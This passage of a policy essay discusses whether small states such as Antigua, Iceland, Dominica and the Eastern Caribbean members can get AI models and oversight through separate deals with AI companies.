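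But a small state negotiating a separate deal may find it hard to refuse the other side's terms. In July 2026 Ronald Sanders, the Antiguan ambassador who has argued the gambling case at the WTO, asked how a country should respond when a powerful friend's terms exceed its legal, financial and institutional capacity. *Transparency, sovereignty, and the challenge of power* (Sanders, 2026) describes this question as central to current American talks with several governments. An AI company also cannot bind its own government. The American order of June 2026 would have overridden any promise of access to Fable 5 that Anthropic had made to a foreign ministry. Deals also favour states that have something to offer. Iceland is rich and has a language that AI companies wanted their models to learn, while Dominica would negotiate from a much weaker position.

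Separate deals are probably the quickest way for a small state to get AI models on good terms, since serving a small country costs the company so little. But they are a poor way to get oversight, because each government still has to check what it has bought. The eight Eastern Caribbean members could each sign their own contracts and still share the engineers who test the systems.
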